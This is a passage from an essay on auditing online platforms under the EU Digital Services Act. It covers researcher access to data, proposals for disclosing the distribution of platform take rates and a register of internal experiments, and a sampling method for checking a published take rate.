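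Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data", and that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. Auditors could use totals to calculate a pooled take rate, but not to see how the rate varies. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the access rules helpful but not a perfect solution, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. X is still putting the rules into practice. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the platform six months to comply, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

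### Three proposals

One proposal is to give a trusted auditor internal access to the company. Pasquale suggested that companies deposit their algorithms with experts who keep them confidential. Sandvig and colleagues thought this would make code audits more practical but would probably not work, because nobody can tell how such complicated software behaves just by reading it. With access to the live system, its data and the company's accounts, the auditor could examine the rule, the objective and the split. But the public would have to trust the auditor's word, and under the DSA the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* mentions rotating audit firms or funding a public body instead.

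Another proposal is for companies to publish the distribution of their take rates. A cleaning platform could report each quarter what share of its jobs had a take rate below 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on, along with the pooled rate. These figures would show the variation that a steady average can hide, without requiring the company to reveal its pricing method. The company could still choose definitions that make its figures look better, for example by leaving discounts out of its share, so regulators would have to write the definitions. The proposal fits ride-hailing, delivery and other platforms that pass on a customer's payment. It would help little with search advertising, where Google sells its own space, or with rankings that steer shoppers to a worse product.

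For those cases, the most useful disclosure would be the company's own experiments. These experiments can measure in a week what an outsider might need two and a half years to detect, and the measure of success managers choose is good evidence of the objective. Google's disclosure order covers some auction changes but not tests on a fraction of traffic. Companies would object that they run thousands of tests and that rivals could learn from them. A confidential register, open to regulators, would address much of the concern about rivals. Companies would have to enter each test before seeing the result so that they couldn't leave out embarrassing ones. Even a full register would contain only what the company chose to measure, which might be revenue and clicks but not whether users were better off.

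Checking a published take rate would be much easier than any of the audits above. If take rates vary from job to job with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an auditor can estimate the average to within about 1.5 points by drawing 400 jobs at random from the company's accounts and comparing each job's price with the worker's pay, without reading any code.
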